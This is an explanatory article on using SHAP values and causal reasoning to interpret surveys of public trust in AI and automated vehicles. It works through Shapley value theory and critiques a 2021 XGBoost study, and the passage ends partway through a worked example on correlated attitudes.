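# Using SHAP on survey data to find what drives trust in AI

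## Trust surveys, Shapley values and causal claims

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a model's prediction among the inputs that produced it. Researchers who study public trust in artificial intelligence use it to analyze surveys that ask people how far they trust an AI system, what they think of its benefits and risks, and about themselves. They train a model to predict the trust answer from the other answers, then use SHAP to rank those answers by how much they affect the predictions. If perceived benefit ranks first, a company that wants more trust might decide to work on perceived benefit. Whether that would help depends on what SHAP measures and on what must be true for a change in one attitude to cause a change in another.

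### Who asks, and what they mean by trust

People who survey trust in AI mostly do so to inform decisions. For *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a University of Melbourne team working with KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Their stated aim was to inform public policy and the practice of industry and government. They found 46% of people willing to trust AI systems, 35% unwilling and 19% neither. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) puts the share willing at 39% in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones. In the 17 countries the team had also surveyed in late 2022, the use of AI at work had risen sharply two years later, while willingness to rely on AI had fallen in most of them.

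Governments and firms that want people to adopt AI would like to know how to respond to numbers like these, so the Melbourne team looked for the "drivers" of trust. The strongest in their model was institutional, with a coefficient of 0.62, against −0.08 for concern about risks. People trust AI more when they think existing laws are sufficient and have confidence in the bodies that develop and use it. Makers of automated vehicles have a similar interest. *Modeling Dispositional and Initial learned Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Ayoub, Yang and Zhou, 2020) starts from the observation that the public seems reluctant to adopt the technology, and suggests that trust may be the most critical barrier. It also looks for what drives trust, but uses SHAP instead of coefficients.

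Much of this research takes its definition of trust from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are exposed to some harm. Beliefs about a system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is the resulting behaviour, such as engaging the autopilot or accepting an answer, and it may not match trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still work by hand because there is no time to switch it on or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

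A rival definition, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which makes it an intention, the step after attitude. *Trust Us*, a paper on these two much-cited definitions, connects them with a simple model in which a person weighs the attitude against perceived risk to form the intention. The Melbourne team asked "How willing are you to trust AI", which is closer to intention than to attitude. On the *Trust Us* account, perceived risk is already part of what this question measures, so it would not be surprising if it predicted the answer.

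More trust is also not always better. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and a system's capabilities. Overtrust exceeds those capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. As an example of overtrust, they cite the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of distrust is that some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the potential benefits. They also use "resolution" for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A person who trusts an excellent system and a mediocre one almost equally has poor resolution, even if their average level of trust is about right.

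A survey of general attitudes can't show whether people's trust in AI is well calibrated. Someone who rates their trust at 6 out of 7 may be well calibrated or badly overtrusting, and the rating is the same either way. To tell the two apart, researchers need an experiment that measures how well a particular system performs and whether people follow it when it is right.

### How answers become numbers

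Most of the questions use a rating scale. For example, Ayoub and colleagues asked how beneficial it is to use an autonomous vehicle, with answers from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). Other questions had yes-or-no answers, which are coded as 1 or 0. Each respondent becomes a row of numbers, such as benefit 6, risk 3, trust 5. Trust, in the last column, is the outcome, and the other columns are predictors.

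Researchers can keep the trust rating or average several ratings into a score, which treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 6 to 7. They can also split the scale in two. Ayoub and colleagues counted the three answers above the midpoint as trust and the three below it as distrust. Their description doesn't say where an answer of exactly 4 belongs, yet the two groups, of 624 and 430 people, add up to all 1,054 respondents they kept. Splitting the scale makes the model simpler to train and its accuracy easy to state, but it also changes the question. The model now has to distinguish a 3 from a 5 but not a 5 from a 7, so an attitude will get no credit for separating mildly trusting people from enthusiastic ones.

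### Shapley's problem

SHAP is based on a calculation that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, according to *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008). The calculation comes from cooperative game theory, the study of what groups can gain by acting together. It addresses how much of their joint earnings each player in a group should receive, given what every smaller group of them could have earned without the others.

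Shapley's answer is to let the players arrive one at a time, give each the amount by which the group's earnings rise on arrival, and average over every possible order. In Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, the value is a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Write $N$ for the set of all $n$ players and $v(S)$ for what a group $S$ can earn by itself, with $v(\varnothing) = 0$. The share of player $i$ is

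$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is what $i$ adds to the group $S$. The fraction in front is the share of the $n!$ arrival orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

In a standard toy example, two players each own a right-hand glove and a third owns a left-hand glove. A pair is worth 1 and a single glove is worth nothing. The owner of the left-hand glove completes a pair in four of the six possible arrival orders, all except the two in which that player comes first, and so gets 4/6. Each owner of a right-hand glove completes a pair in only one order, arriving second, just after the left-hand glove, and so gets 1/6. The right-hand owners get less because either can replace the other.

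The reason to average over orders is that no other rule has all four of these properties.

- Efficiency. The shares add up to $v(N)$, with nothing left over.
- Symmetry. If $i$ and $j$ add the same amount to every group that contains neither, they get the same share.
- Additivity. If two games $v$ and $w$ have the same players, a player's share in the combined game $v + w$ is the sum of that player's shares in the two.
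- Null player. A player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.

The null player, symmetry, efficiency and additivity axioms together allow only one way to divide the payoff. Any game is a sum of synergies, one for each group of players, where a group's synergy is what it earns beyond the synergies of all the smaller groups inside it. In a game with a single synergy, belonging to a group $T$, players outside $T$ are null players and get zero. Players inside $T$ are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency makes each share the synergy divided by the number of players in $T$. By additivity, a player's payoff in the full game is the sum of their shares of all the synergies.

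All four properties concern how to divide the earnings for a given function $v$, but they do not restrict how $v$ is chosen. In applications to surveys, that choice matters a good deal.

### One respondent, two attitudes

In this constructed example, a respondent sees large benefits in AI and little risk. A model predicts trust on a scale from 0 to 100, and its average prediction over the sample is 50. It predicts 65 given only the respondent's benefit answer, 60 given only the risk answer, and 70 given both. The Shapley calculation divides the 20 points above the average between the two answers, which can be added in either order.

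| Order | Credit to benefit | Credit to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit, then risk | 65 − 50 = 15 | 70 − 65 = 5 |
| Risk, then benefit | 70 − 60 = 10 | 60 − 50 = 10 |
| Average of the two | 12.5 | 7.5 |

Perceived benefit gets 12.5 points and perceived risk 7.5. Calculating from synergies gives the same result. Benefit alone has a synergy of 15 and risk alone has one of 10. Together they come to 20 rather than 25, so the pair has a synergy of −5, which is split equally, with −2.5 going to each. The negative synergy means that the two answers' contributions to the prediction partly overlap, so whichever is added second adds less than it would alone.

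The 12.5 points describe how the model produced a prediction of 70 for a person with a given set of attitudes. They don't show what would happen if those attitudes changed.

### From players to predictors

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave SHAP its name and present form. SHAP treats the predictors as players in a cooperative game and divides among them the gap between the model's prediction for one respondent and its average prediction. Each predictor's share is its SHAP value, so each respondent has a separate set of SHAP values that adds up exactly to that respondent's gap.

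That leaves $v(S)$, the value function, which has to say what the model would predict if only the answers in $S$ were known. Most models cannot run with gaps in their input. Lundberg and Lee therefore fill the gaps in many ways and average the results. With $f$ for the model, $X$ for the answers of a randomly chosen person and $x$ for those of the respondent in question,

$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] - E\bigl[f(X)\bigr].$$

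The first term is the average prediction over people who share the respondent's answers to the questions in $S$, and the second is the average over everyone. In practice, researchers may fill in the unknown answers from people with similar known answers (conditional SHAP) or from the whole sample (marginal SHAP). The two methods can give different results when the answers correlate.

For a linear model with independent predictors, the SHAP value of a question is its weight times the respondent's distance from the average answer. If predicted trust rises by $w_j$ points for every step on question $j$, a respondent who answers $x_j$ gets a SHAP value of $w_j (x_j - E[X_j])$. With a weight of 4 points per step and an average benefit rating of 4.5, somebody who answers 6 gets a SHAP value of 6 for benefit.

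Lundberg and Lee restate the uniqueness result for models, using three conditions of their own. Local accuracy requires that the shares add up to the prediction. Missingness requires that an absent input gets no credit. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, that input's share does not go down.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses an example to show why consistency matters. A small decision tree gives a disease risk score of 80 to patients with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average score is 20, which leaves 60 points to divide between the two symptoms for a patient who has both. When 34 people recruited online were asked to divide the points, the most common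 answer was an even split, which is also the SHAP answer. A second tree adds 10 points for anyone with a cough, raising the average to 25 and the patient's score to 90. An older method assigns credit in the order the tree checks the symptoms. The second tree checks cough first, so the method gives cough 25 points and fever 40. Cough's credit has dropped below fever's even though cough has become more important in the model. SHAP averages over both orders and gives cough 35 points and fever 30.

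The example uses trees because survey researchers often do. Models such as XGBoost add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each of which sorts respondents by questions like "is the benefit rating above 4?" Shapley values used to be slow to compute for these models because the formula runs over every subset of predictors, and 20 predictors have 1,048,576 subsets. TreeSHAP, the algorithm in the same 2018 paper, avoids this by passing all subsets down a tree at once and tracking what proportion of them reaches each leaf. It follows the respondent's branch when the tree splits on a known answer, and follows both branches when the answer is unknown, weighting each by the share of training cases that went that way. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, and with $M$ predictors, the running time falls from order $TL2^M$ to order $TLD^2$. Lundberg and colleagues report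 explaining a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 predictors, in 0.08 seconds.

The method's speed probably explains much of its spread, but it also makes some choices easy to overlook. In *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019), the walk down the tree just described is the default, and a separate option treats the predictors as independent. A researcher who runs the software without checking which option is in use has still chosen a value function.

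SHAP values can also mislead because of their units, since the same value can represent different changes in probability. When the outcome is trust or distrust, the model usually works in log-odds, $\ln\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of trust, and Ayoub and colleagues report their SHAP values in this unit. A SHAP value of +1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises the predicted probability from 50% to 73% for one respondent but only from 90% to 96% for another.

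To rank predictors, researchers use the mean absolute SHAP, which is the average size of a predictor's SHAP values across all respondents, ignoring their signs. If the signs were kept, positive and negative values would largely cancel. However, the mean absolute SHAP doesn't show the direction or shape of the effect. A predictor that moves everyone's prediction by 5 points has the same mean absolute SHAP as one that moves the predictions for a tenth of the sample by 50 points and leaves the rest unchanged.

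Mean absolute SHAP also depends on how much people's answers differ. In the linear case, it is the size of the weight times the typical distance from the average answer. If nearly everyone in a sample rates the benefits of AI at 6, benefit will rank low however heavily the model weights it. For this reason alone, a ranking from one country may not hold in another, even if attitudes affect trust in the same way in both.

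### Three meanings of "driver"

Calling perceived benefit a driver of trust could mean three things. The first is that knowing people's views on benefit helps to predict their trust. The second is that a particular model uses the benefit answer to make its predictions. The third is that changing people's views on benefit would change their trust. Only the third is a reason to act, and none of the three guarantees either of the others.

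When two survey questions measure nearly the same thing, the answers to one can predict trust even if the model doesn't use them. Ayoub and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between how fearful and how nervous people felt when driving, and removed nervousness before they trained their model. Nervousness would presumably have predicted trust about as well as fear did, but the model could not use it.

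SHAP describes how a model uses its inputs. Lundberg and colleagues define an interpretable model in the same terms, as one where "we can understand how the model uses the input features to make predictions". Their abstract then mentions mortality risk factors in the US population, which describes people rather than a model. It is easy, and very common, to move from claims about a model to claims about people in this way.

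A model can rely on a survey answer to predict trust even if what the answer measures has little effect on trust. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found a correlation of 0.48 between trusting AI and using it, so a model could rely heavily on how often people use AI, and that answer would help it predict trust. But the Melbourne team treats trust as underpinning adoption. If that is right, part of the correlation comes from trust leading people to use AI, and getting people to use AI more might raise their trust less than the model's reliance on that answer suggests.

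The study's finding about institutions needs the same care. The predictors in its model explain 79% of the variance in trust, which is a lot, but this figure measures how well the model fits differences between people at one time. Between 2022 and 2024, trust fell in most of the 17 countries compared, while people's views on whether the laws were adequate did not change overall, so the fall was probably not caused by a loss of faith in the law. This does not refute the claim that better laws would raise trust, because a factor can affect trust even if it did not change in those two years. The institutional factor also includes confidence in companies and governments. But the comparison does suggest that the factors that distinguish trusting from distrustful people may not be the ones that change trust over time.

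The team also asked people directly, and four in five respondents said they would be more willing to trust an AI system with assurance mechanisms in place, such as independent checks or human oversight. This is a causal claim, because it concerns what would happen if something changed, but it rests on people's predictions of how they would react to a change they had not yet seen.

### Causal graphs and the do-operator

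Statisticians and computer scientists distinguish causal claims from claims about correlations with a notation due mostly to Judea Pearl. A causal graph is a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. The do-operator represents an intervention. $P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the distribution of $Y$ among people who happen to have $X = x$, while $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ is the distribution $Y$ would have if an outside intervention set $X$ to $x$ for everybody. Intervening on $X$ removes every arrow that points into $X$, because its usual causes no longer determine it, and leaves all other arrows in place. The causal effect of $X$ on trust is the difference in trust between interventions that set $X$ to different values.

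The two quantities differ when there is a confounder, a variable that affects both the predictor and trust. Income is a plausible confounder here. In the Melbourne survey, 69% of people with high incomes thought existing AI regulation was sufficient, against 28% of those with low incomes, and the high earners were also about twice as likely to trust AI. In an exaggerated, hypothetical version of this, opinions about the laws have no effect on trust. Half the population has a high income. Among high earners, 70% think the laws are adequate and 70% trust AI. Among low earners, both figures are 30%. Within each income group, people who think the laws are adequate are exactly as likely to trust AI as people who don't.

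Across the whole population, 58% of those who think the laws adequate trust AI, and 42% of the others do. Intervention gives a different answer:

$$P(\text{trust} \mid do(\text{adequate})) = \sum_{\text{income}} P(\text{trust} \mid \text{adequate}, \text{income})\,P(\text{income}) = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.5.$$

Suppose half the population trusts AI now, and half would still trust it if everyone came to think the laws adequate. A model that uses only people's opinion of the laws will still predict 58% trust in one opinion group and 42% in the other. The SHAP values are then +8 and −8 percentage points, and the mean absolute SHAP is 8 points. SHAP correctly shows that the model uses the opinion, but the opinion's causal effect on trust is zero. If the researchers had asked about income and included it, the model could have learned that the opinion adds nothing, though whether the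 opinion's SHAP values were zero would still depend on the value function.

Adding a variable to the model can also hide a cause of trust if the variable is a mediator, meaning that it lies on the path between that cause and trust. People with some training in AI were almost twice as likely to trust it in the Melbourne survey, and they also expected benefits more often (89% against 79%). Suppose that training raises trust only by showing people what the tools are good for, so that the causal graph is training → expected benefit → trust. Once the model includes expected benefit, training adds no information about trust, and a well-fitted model may not use training at all. Training would then come last in the ranking, even though it raises trust in this example and a government or an employer can provide it.

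The arrow between training and expected benefit could also point the other way. People who already expect benefits from AI may sign up for training, and their expectations may also make them trust AI (training ← expected benefit → trust). Expected benefit is then a confounder, and training has no effect on trust. Both graphs imply that training is associated with trust in the sample as a whole, but not among people who expect the same benefit. No model trained on those three answers can distinguish between the graphs, even with a larger sample. Establishing the direction of the arrows requires an experiment, knowledge of which came first, or background knowledge, such as the fact that opinions about AI law seldom determine what people earn.

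Another difficulty is that nobody can set attitudes directly. A company might raise perceived benefit to 6 by making its system more accurate or by buying advertisements, and $do(\text{benefit} = 6)$ does not distinguish between the two. Trust could rise by the same amount either way, but if trust matched the system's abilities to begin with, the advertisements would lead to overtrust.

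## A 2021 survey on automated vehicles: from answers to a ranking

Ayoub and colleagues published an early example of the method, a study of automated vehicles, in a transport psychology journal in 2021. They report enough numbers for readers to follow the work from the raw answers to the ranking, and then to their advice to car makers.

### The survey and the model

They recruited 1,175 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them $0.20 each. They removed people whose driving experience did not fit their age, who answered every question in the same pattern or who finished too quickly. That left 1,054. The sample was fairly young, with 38% aged 25 to 34 and only 6% aged 65 or over.

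Besides the trust question, the survey had 23 questions. Six covered background, such as age, education and years of driving. Others asked about knowledge of automated vehicles, eagerness to adopt new technology, experience, perceived benefit and perceived risk. Four asked whether the respondent would let someone of a given age ride alone. The last six asked how respondents feel when they drive an ordinary car, since most had no experience of an automated one.

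Even so, 22.7% said they had been in an autonomous vehicle, which seems high for the time. According to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026), only 5% of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents had recently used a driverless ride service. The questions differ, but some of the 22.7% were probably thinking of a car with driver assistance.

Ayoub and colleagues removed two predictors that correlated strongly with others, then trained XGBoost on the remaining 21 to distinguish the 624 trusting respondents from the 430 distrustful ones. They used ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the respondents into ten groups, training on nine and testing on the tenth, and repeating until they had tested on each group.

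The model classified 85.5% of people correctly. Guessing "trust" for everyone would have been right for 59%, so the answers carry a lot of information about trust. The model's advantage over simpler models is much smaller. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted answers to get the log-odds of trust, classified 83.1% correctly, or about 25 fewer people.

Even that difference is doubtful. Ayoub and colleagues report that XGBoost found 91.6% of the trusting respondents, and that 82.5% of the people it labelled as trusting were labelled correctly. With 624 trusting respondents and 430 others, these figures imply an accuracy of about 83.5%. Averaging over the ten folds might explain part of the mismatch with the reported accuracy. If 83.5% is closer to the truth, logistic regression did about as well, and its weights could reasonably have been used for a ranking too.

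### The ranking in log-odds

SHAP put perceived benefit first and perceived risk second. Excitement about driving, knowledge of automated vehicles and eagerness to adopt new technology came next.

Ayoub and colleagues give the size of the effect for six predictors, summed over all respondents. A sum grows with the sample, so the average per respondent is easier to interpret. The average is 945.94 / 1,054 = 0.90 log-odds for benefit and 543.47 / 1,054 = 0.52 for risk.

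| Predictor | Summed effect | Average per respondent | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived benefit | 945.94 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Perceived risk | 543.47 | 0.52 | −0.37 |
| Knowledge | 265.51 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Eagerness to adopt | 234.70 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Excitement about driving | 233.42 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Years of driving | 190.59 | 0.18 | −0.24 |

An effect of 0.90 moves a predicted probability of trust from 50% to 71%, and an effect of 0.52 moves it from 50% to 63%. These sums leave out interactions, in which the effect of one answer depends on another. That is probably why excitement is third in the published ranking but fifth here. Benefit is well ahead and risk is a clear second, but the order of the next three means little.

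Willingness to let a 13-to-17-year-old ride alone, which is close to being trust itself, was sixth in the published ranking. The same question about younger children ranked much lower, which surprised Ayoub and colleagues. They wondered whether this was because respondents had not been told whose children were meant.

A simpler explanation is that answers to the teenager question varied more. For each of the two younger age groups, 89% of respondents said no, compared with 70% for teenagers. If yes is coded as 1 and no as 0, the average distance from the mean answer is 2 × 0.11 × 0.89 = 0.20 for each younger group and 2 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.42 for teenagers. The teenager question would therefore get about twice the credit even if a linear model gave all three questions the same weight.

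### Reading the plots

Studies like this usually show SHAP values in two types of plot, which Lundberg and colleagues proposed as replacements for older charts. One is the summary plot, which has a row for each predictor, ordered by mean absolute SHAP value. Each row has one dot per respondent. The dot's horizontal position shows the SHAP value, and its colour shows the respondent's answer, on a scale from blue for low to red for high.

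In the benefit row, the dots range from almost −2.5 for low ratings to almost +2 for high ones. The model's average output is 0.54 log-odds, or a 63% chance of trust. For someone whose other SHAP values sum to zero, a very low benefit rating would lower the predicted chance to about 12%, and a very high one would raise it to about 93%.

A dependence plot shows one predictor, with its value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis, and colour often shows a different predictor (*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, 2021). If answers did not interact, everyone who gave the same answer would have the same SHAP value for it, so vertical spread among those people is a sign of interaction.

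In the plot for knowledge, the vertical axis shows how much a person's knowledge rating raises or lowers the model's prediction of their trust, which is easy to mistake for trust itself. Among people who rated their knowledge highly, those who saw automated vehicles as risky sit higher on the plot than those who did not. Ayoub and colleagues took this to mean that the knowledgeable people who saw more risk also trusted the vehicles more. They found this counter-intuitive and suggested that such people may believe they can handle risky situations.

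But the plot shows only the part of the prediction that SHAP attributes to knowledge. A high knowledge rating adds slightly more to the prediction for someone who sees high risk. That person's prediction also includes the SHAP value of risk, which is generally negative for high risk ratings and averages 0.52 in size, compared with 0.02 for the interaction between knowledge and risk. The model almost certainly predicts less trust for a knowledgeable person who sees high risk than for an otherwise similar person who sees little, so there may be nothing to explain.

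Ayoub and colleagues also report that benefit correlates at 0.61 with trust but at 0.89 with its own SHAP values, and the other five predictors show the same pattern. They read this as a sign that XGBoost captures correlations better than linear models do. However, the correlation between a predictor and its SHAP values measures how straight the dependence plot is. In a linear model with independent predictors, a SHAP value is a weight times the distance from the average answer, so this correlation would be exactly 1 or −1. A linear model would therefore show a stronger correlation than XGBoost no matter how badly it predicted trust.

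### Why risk outranks knowledge

Risk has twice the average effect of knowledge or eagerness, yet its correlation with trust is weaker. This is possible because a predictor's SHAP values, unlike its correlation with trust, depend on the other predictors in the model. People who know a lot about automated vehicles, or who are keen on new technology, probably also see more benefits in them. If so, the benefit rating already contains much of the information that knowledge and eagerness provide about trust.

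Some invented numbers show how large the difference could be. Suppose a linear model uses only benefit and one other predictor, all on a standard scale, and keep the study's correlations with trust. If knowledge correlates at 0.5 with benefit, its weight beside benefit is

$$\frac{0.41 - 0.5 \times 0.61}{1 - 0.5^2} = 0.14.$$

If risk correlates at only −0.1 with benefit, the same formula gives risk a weight of −0.31. Risk would then affect the predictions more than twice as much as knowledge does, even though it correlates less strongly with trust.

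This explanation is likely but not established, because Ayoub and colleagues do not report how benefit correlates with risk or knowledge. Risk and knowledge do appear nearly unrelated in their data. They class 51% of respondents as high on knowledge, 57% as high on risk and 27.9% as high on both, close to the 29% expected if the two were independent. Among those high on both, 77.5% considered automated vehicles beneficial, compared with 71% of the whole sample, which is at least consistent with a positive correlation between knowledge and benefit. The shape of the relationship between risk and trust could also matter, since a tree model can use a sharp change in trust between two risk ratings that a correlation would understate.

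### Deleting age and nervousness

The two deleted predictors were age, which correlated at 0.88 with years of driving, and nervousness, which correlated at 0.87 with fear. Deleting a predictor from the model doesn't change its influence on trust, and the model can recover most of the lost information from the correlated predictor that stays. SHAP then credits that information to the remaining predictor.

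Years of driving has an average effect of 0.18. Suppose the model is linear and age and years of driving matter equally. Removing age from the model adds 88% of age's effect to that of years of driving, so with age included, years of driving would have had an average effect of about 0.10 (0.18 / 1.88). If only age mattered, 88% of its effect would still be attributed to years of driving.

Ayoub and colleagues cannot distinguish between these cases with the survey data, and their discussion does not keep the two predictors separate. They write of "age (years of driving)" and support their result with research on the attitudes of older people. A car maker would want to know whether age or long experience of driving makes people wary. A new driver aged 60 should be less wary than other people of that age if the cause is experience, but about as wary if it is age.

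Similarly, fear in this model partly stands for nervousness, but fear did not reach the top five, so little hangs on it here.

There are still good reasons to delete correlated predictors. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that retraining a model with a different random seed can reverse the order of correlated predictors, and that 68% of 77 public datasets showed this instability. In *Accurate predictive model of band gap with selected important features* (2025), a materials study, the SHAP ranking from all 18 predictors differed from the ranking after the strongly correlated ones were removed. Deleting one predictor from each correlated pair prevents the two from swapping places, but it means the researcher has chosen which of them appears in the ranking.

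Researchers can at least state a rule for that decision. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes a rule of deleting the lower-ranked predictor of a correlated pair unless it is in the top ten, though the correlations may already have distorted the ranking. Ayoub and colleagues deleted their two predictors before training and give no reason for keeping fear over nervousness. Reporting the pair under a joint name, such as "fear or nervousness", would help, as would training the model again with nervousness instead of fear and showing both rankings.

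### Would offering people a ride raise trust?

Ayoub and colleagues recommend that manufacturers let more people try automated vehicles, especially those who see high risks or no benefits, to improve their trust. They base this on two interactions. Among people who rated the benefits low, those who had been in an automated vehicle appear higher in the benefit plot than those who had not. The same is true in the risk plot among people who rated the risk high.

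Both interactions are small. Their sums are 22.13 and 41.67, or an average of 0.02 and 0.04 log-odds per respondent. Near a probability of 50%, an effect of 0.04 changes the probability by one percentage point. The gap between people with and without the experience must be wider than this average, because fewer than a quarter had it, but it is still small compared with the effects of benefit and risk themselves.

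The pattern also reverses among the 71% of the sample who rated the benefits high. In this group, people who had been in an automated vehicle have lower SHAP values for benefit. The same reasoning would imply that manufacturers should avoid offering rides to most people. In any case, these plots show the SHAP values of benefit and risk. The SHAP values of the question about having been in an automated vehicle would be more relevant, but that question was not among the top six.

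Its low rank is weak evidence that rides don't affect trust, though. A ride might affect trust by changing how people see the benefits and risks, and Ayoub and colleagues cite earlier research that associated experience with higher perceived benefit and lower perceived risk. SHAP could then attribute much of the ride's effect to these mediators.

The data show that a model can usually predict whether someone in this sample is trusting or distrustful, and that it relies mainly on how they rate benefit and risk. The advice also assumes that, after a ride, people who had never been in an automated vehicle would trust it as much as otherwise similar people who had already been in one. This assumption fails if the people with experience were different beforehand in ways the survey did not measure.

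J.D. Power (2024), a consumer research firm, found that 76% of people who had ridden in a robotaxi were confident about riding in a self-driving vehicle, compared with 20% of people who had not. Among people who had not ridden in one but lived in cities with robotaxis, the figure was 34%. J.D. Power treated the difference between riders and non-riders as a sign that experience drives trust. But people choose whether to take a robotaxi, and those who do may well have been confident before they got in. ITS Digest described the riders in the firm's previous study as "new-tech adopters".

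Asking the same people before and after a ride removes this problem. *The effect of ride experience on changing opinions toward autonomous vehicle safety* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 166 people before and after a ride at a 2019 conference in Florida. Before the ride, 72 agreed or strongly agreed that automated vehicles are safe, and afterwards 131 did. *Effect of riding experience on changing opinions toward connected and autonomous vehicle* (Li, Shi and Li, 2024) used the same demonstration to study opinions on vehicles that also communicate with traffic signals. Of 159 people, 51 became more positive about the safety of these vehicles, 28 more negative, and 80 did not change.

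The people at the conference knew more about the technology than most, and they rode along a path of about 200 metres with a human driver ready to take over. In *An Exploration of Users’ Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied conditions closer to ordinary use. They took 30 people with no previous experience on a 15-kilometre trip through Guangzhou in a driverless taxi, and trust rose by 0.74 on a seven-point scale. In *Autonomous Shuttle Operating on Highways and Gravel Roads in Rural America*, 85 older adults also reported more trust after riding in a shuttle, but the rise in their intention to use such vehicles was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

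Together, these studies give more reason to believe the advice than the SHAP analysis does. But none of the first three had a control group that answered twice without riding, so some of the change may come from answering the questions again or from wanting to please the hosts. In the Guangzhou study, every ride also went smoothly.

The vehicle's performance seems to matter a great deal. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues, including Yang and Zhou, randomly assigned 70 people to receive alarming information about automated vehicles, reassuring information or none. The information clearly changed their initial trust. Everyone then watched one video of a vehicle driving well and another of a vehicle making errors. Each group's average trust was between 5.1 and 5.4 out of 7 after the good drive and between 3.2 and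 3.5 after the bad one. The gap between the alarmed and reassured groups had shrunk to about a quarter of a point.

The experiment partly supports the high rank of risk, because the survey also measured trust among people who mostly had no experience. But the reassuring text was about lives that automated vehicles could save, which is as much a benefit as a lower risk, so it is unclear whether beliefs about risk or benefit were responsible. The experiment is also relevant to the advice on rides, because it suggests that a bad ride could lower trust.

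If the vehicles are unsafe, a good ride could also produce overtrust. The alarming text in the experiment gave accident rates of 9.1 per million miles for self-driving vehicles and 4.1 for human drivers. At those rates, the chance of an accident on a 15-kilometre trip is about 1 in 12,000 with a self-driving vehicle and 1 in 26,000 with a human driver. Passengers would almost always have a smooth trip either way, so they could not tell from one trip which was safer.

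## Two correlated attitudes: how the calculation divides credit

When attitudes are correlated, as eagerness to adopt new technology and perceived benefit probably are in the automated-vehicle study, the credit each one gets depends on the value function, and researchers disagree about which value function is right. Most of their disagreement arises even with only two attitudes, a case small enough to work out by hand.

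### One model, two sets of SHAP values

Suppose a survey measures perceived benefit, $b$, and enjoyment of technology, $e$. Both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A model predicts trust as $f(b, e) = b$. It doesn't use enjoyment, and its average prediction is 0.

The Shapley calculation needs four predictions, and three of them are the same for marginal and conditional SHAP. The prediction is 0 when nothing is known and $b$ when benefit is known, whether or not enjoyment is also known.

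The two versions differ only when enjoyment is known and benefit is not. Marginal SHAP fills in benefit from the whole sample, where it averages 0, so $v(e) = 0$. Conditional SHAP fills it in from people with the same enjoyment rating, whose average benefit rating is $0.8e$, so $v(e) = 0.8e$.

| Order | Marginal: benefit | Marginal: enjoyment | Conditional: benefit | Conditional: enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
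| Benefit, then enjoyment | $b$ | 0 | $b$ | 0 |
| Enjoyment, then benefit | $b$ | 0 | $b - 0.8e$ | $0.8e$ |
| Average of the two | $b$ | 0 | $b - 0.4e$ | $0.4e$ |

Suppose a respondent has $b = 0.5$ and $e = 1.5$, and the model predicts 0.5. Marginal SHAP credits all of it to benefit. Conditional SHAP gives enjoyment +0.6 and benefit −0.1. The benefit credit is negative, even though this person sees more benefit than average and the model's prediction always rises with benefit, because someone who enjoys technology this much would usually rate the benefits at about 1.2. Learning that the rating is only 0.5 lowers the estimate.

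The ranking uses the mean absolute value of each attitude's SHAP values. A normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ has a mean absolute value of $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about $0.80\sigma$. Marginal SHAP therefore gives benefit 0.80 and enjoyment 0. Under conditional SHAP, enjoyment gets $0.4 \times 0.80 = 0.32$. The variance of $b - 0.4e$ is $1 + 0.16 - 2 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.52$, so its standard deviation is about 0.72 and benefit gets $0.72 \times 0.80 = 0.58$.

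If the model uses both answers, $f = \beta_b b + \beta_e e$, and their correlation is $\rho$, the marginal SHAP values are just $\beta_b b$ and $\beta_e e$. The conditional ones are

$$\phi_b = \beta_b b + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_e b - \beta_b e), \qquad \phi_e = \beta_e e + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_b e - \beta_e b).$$

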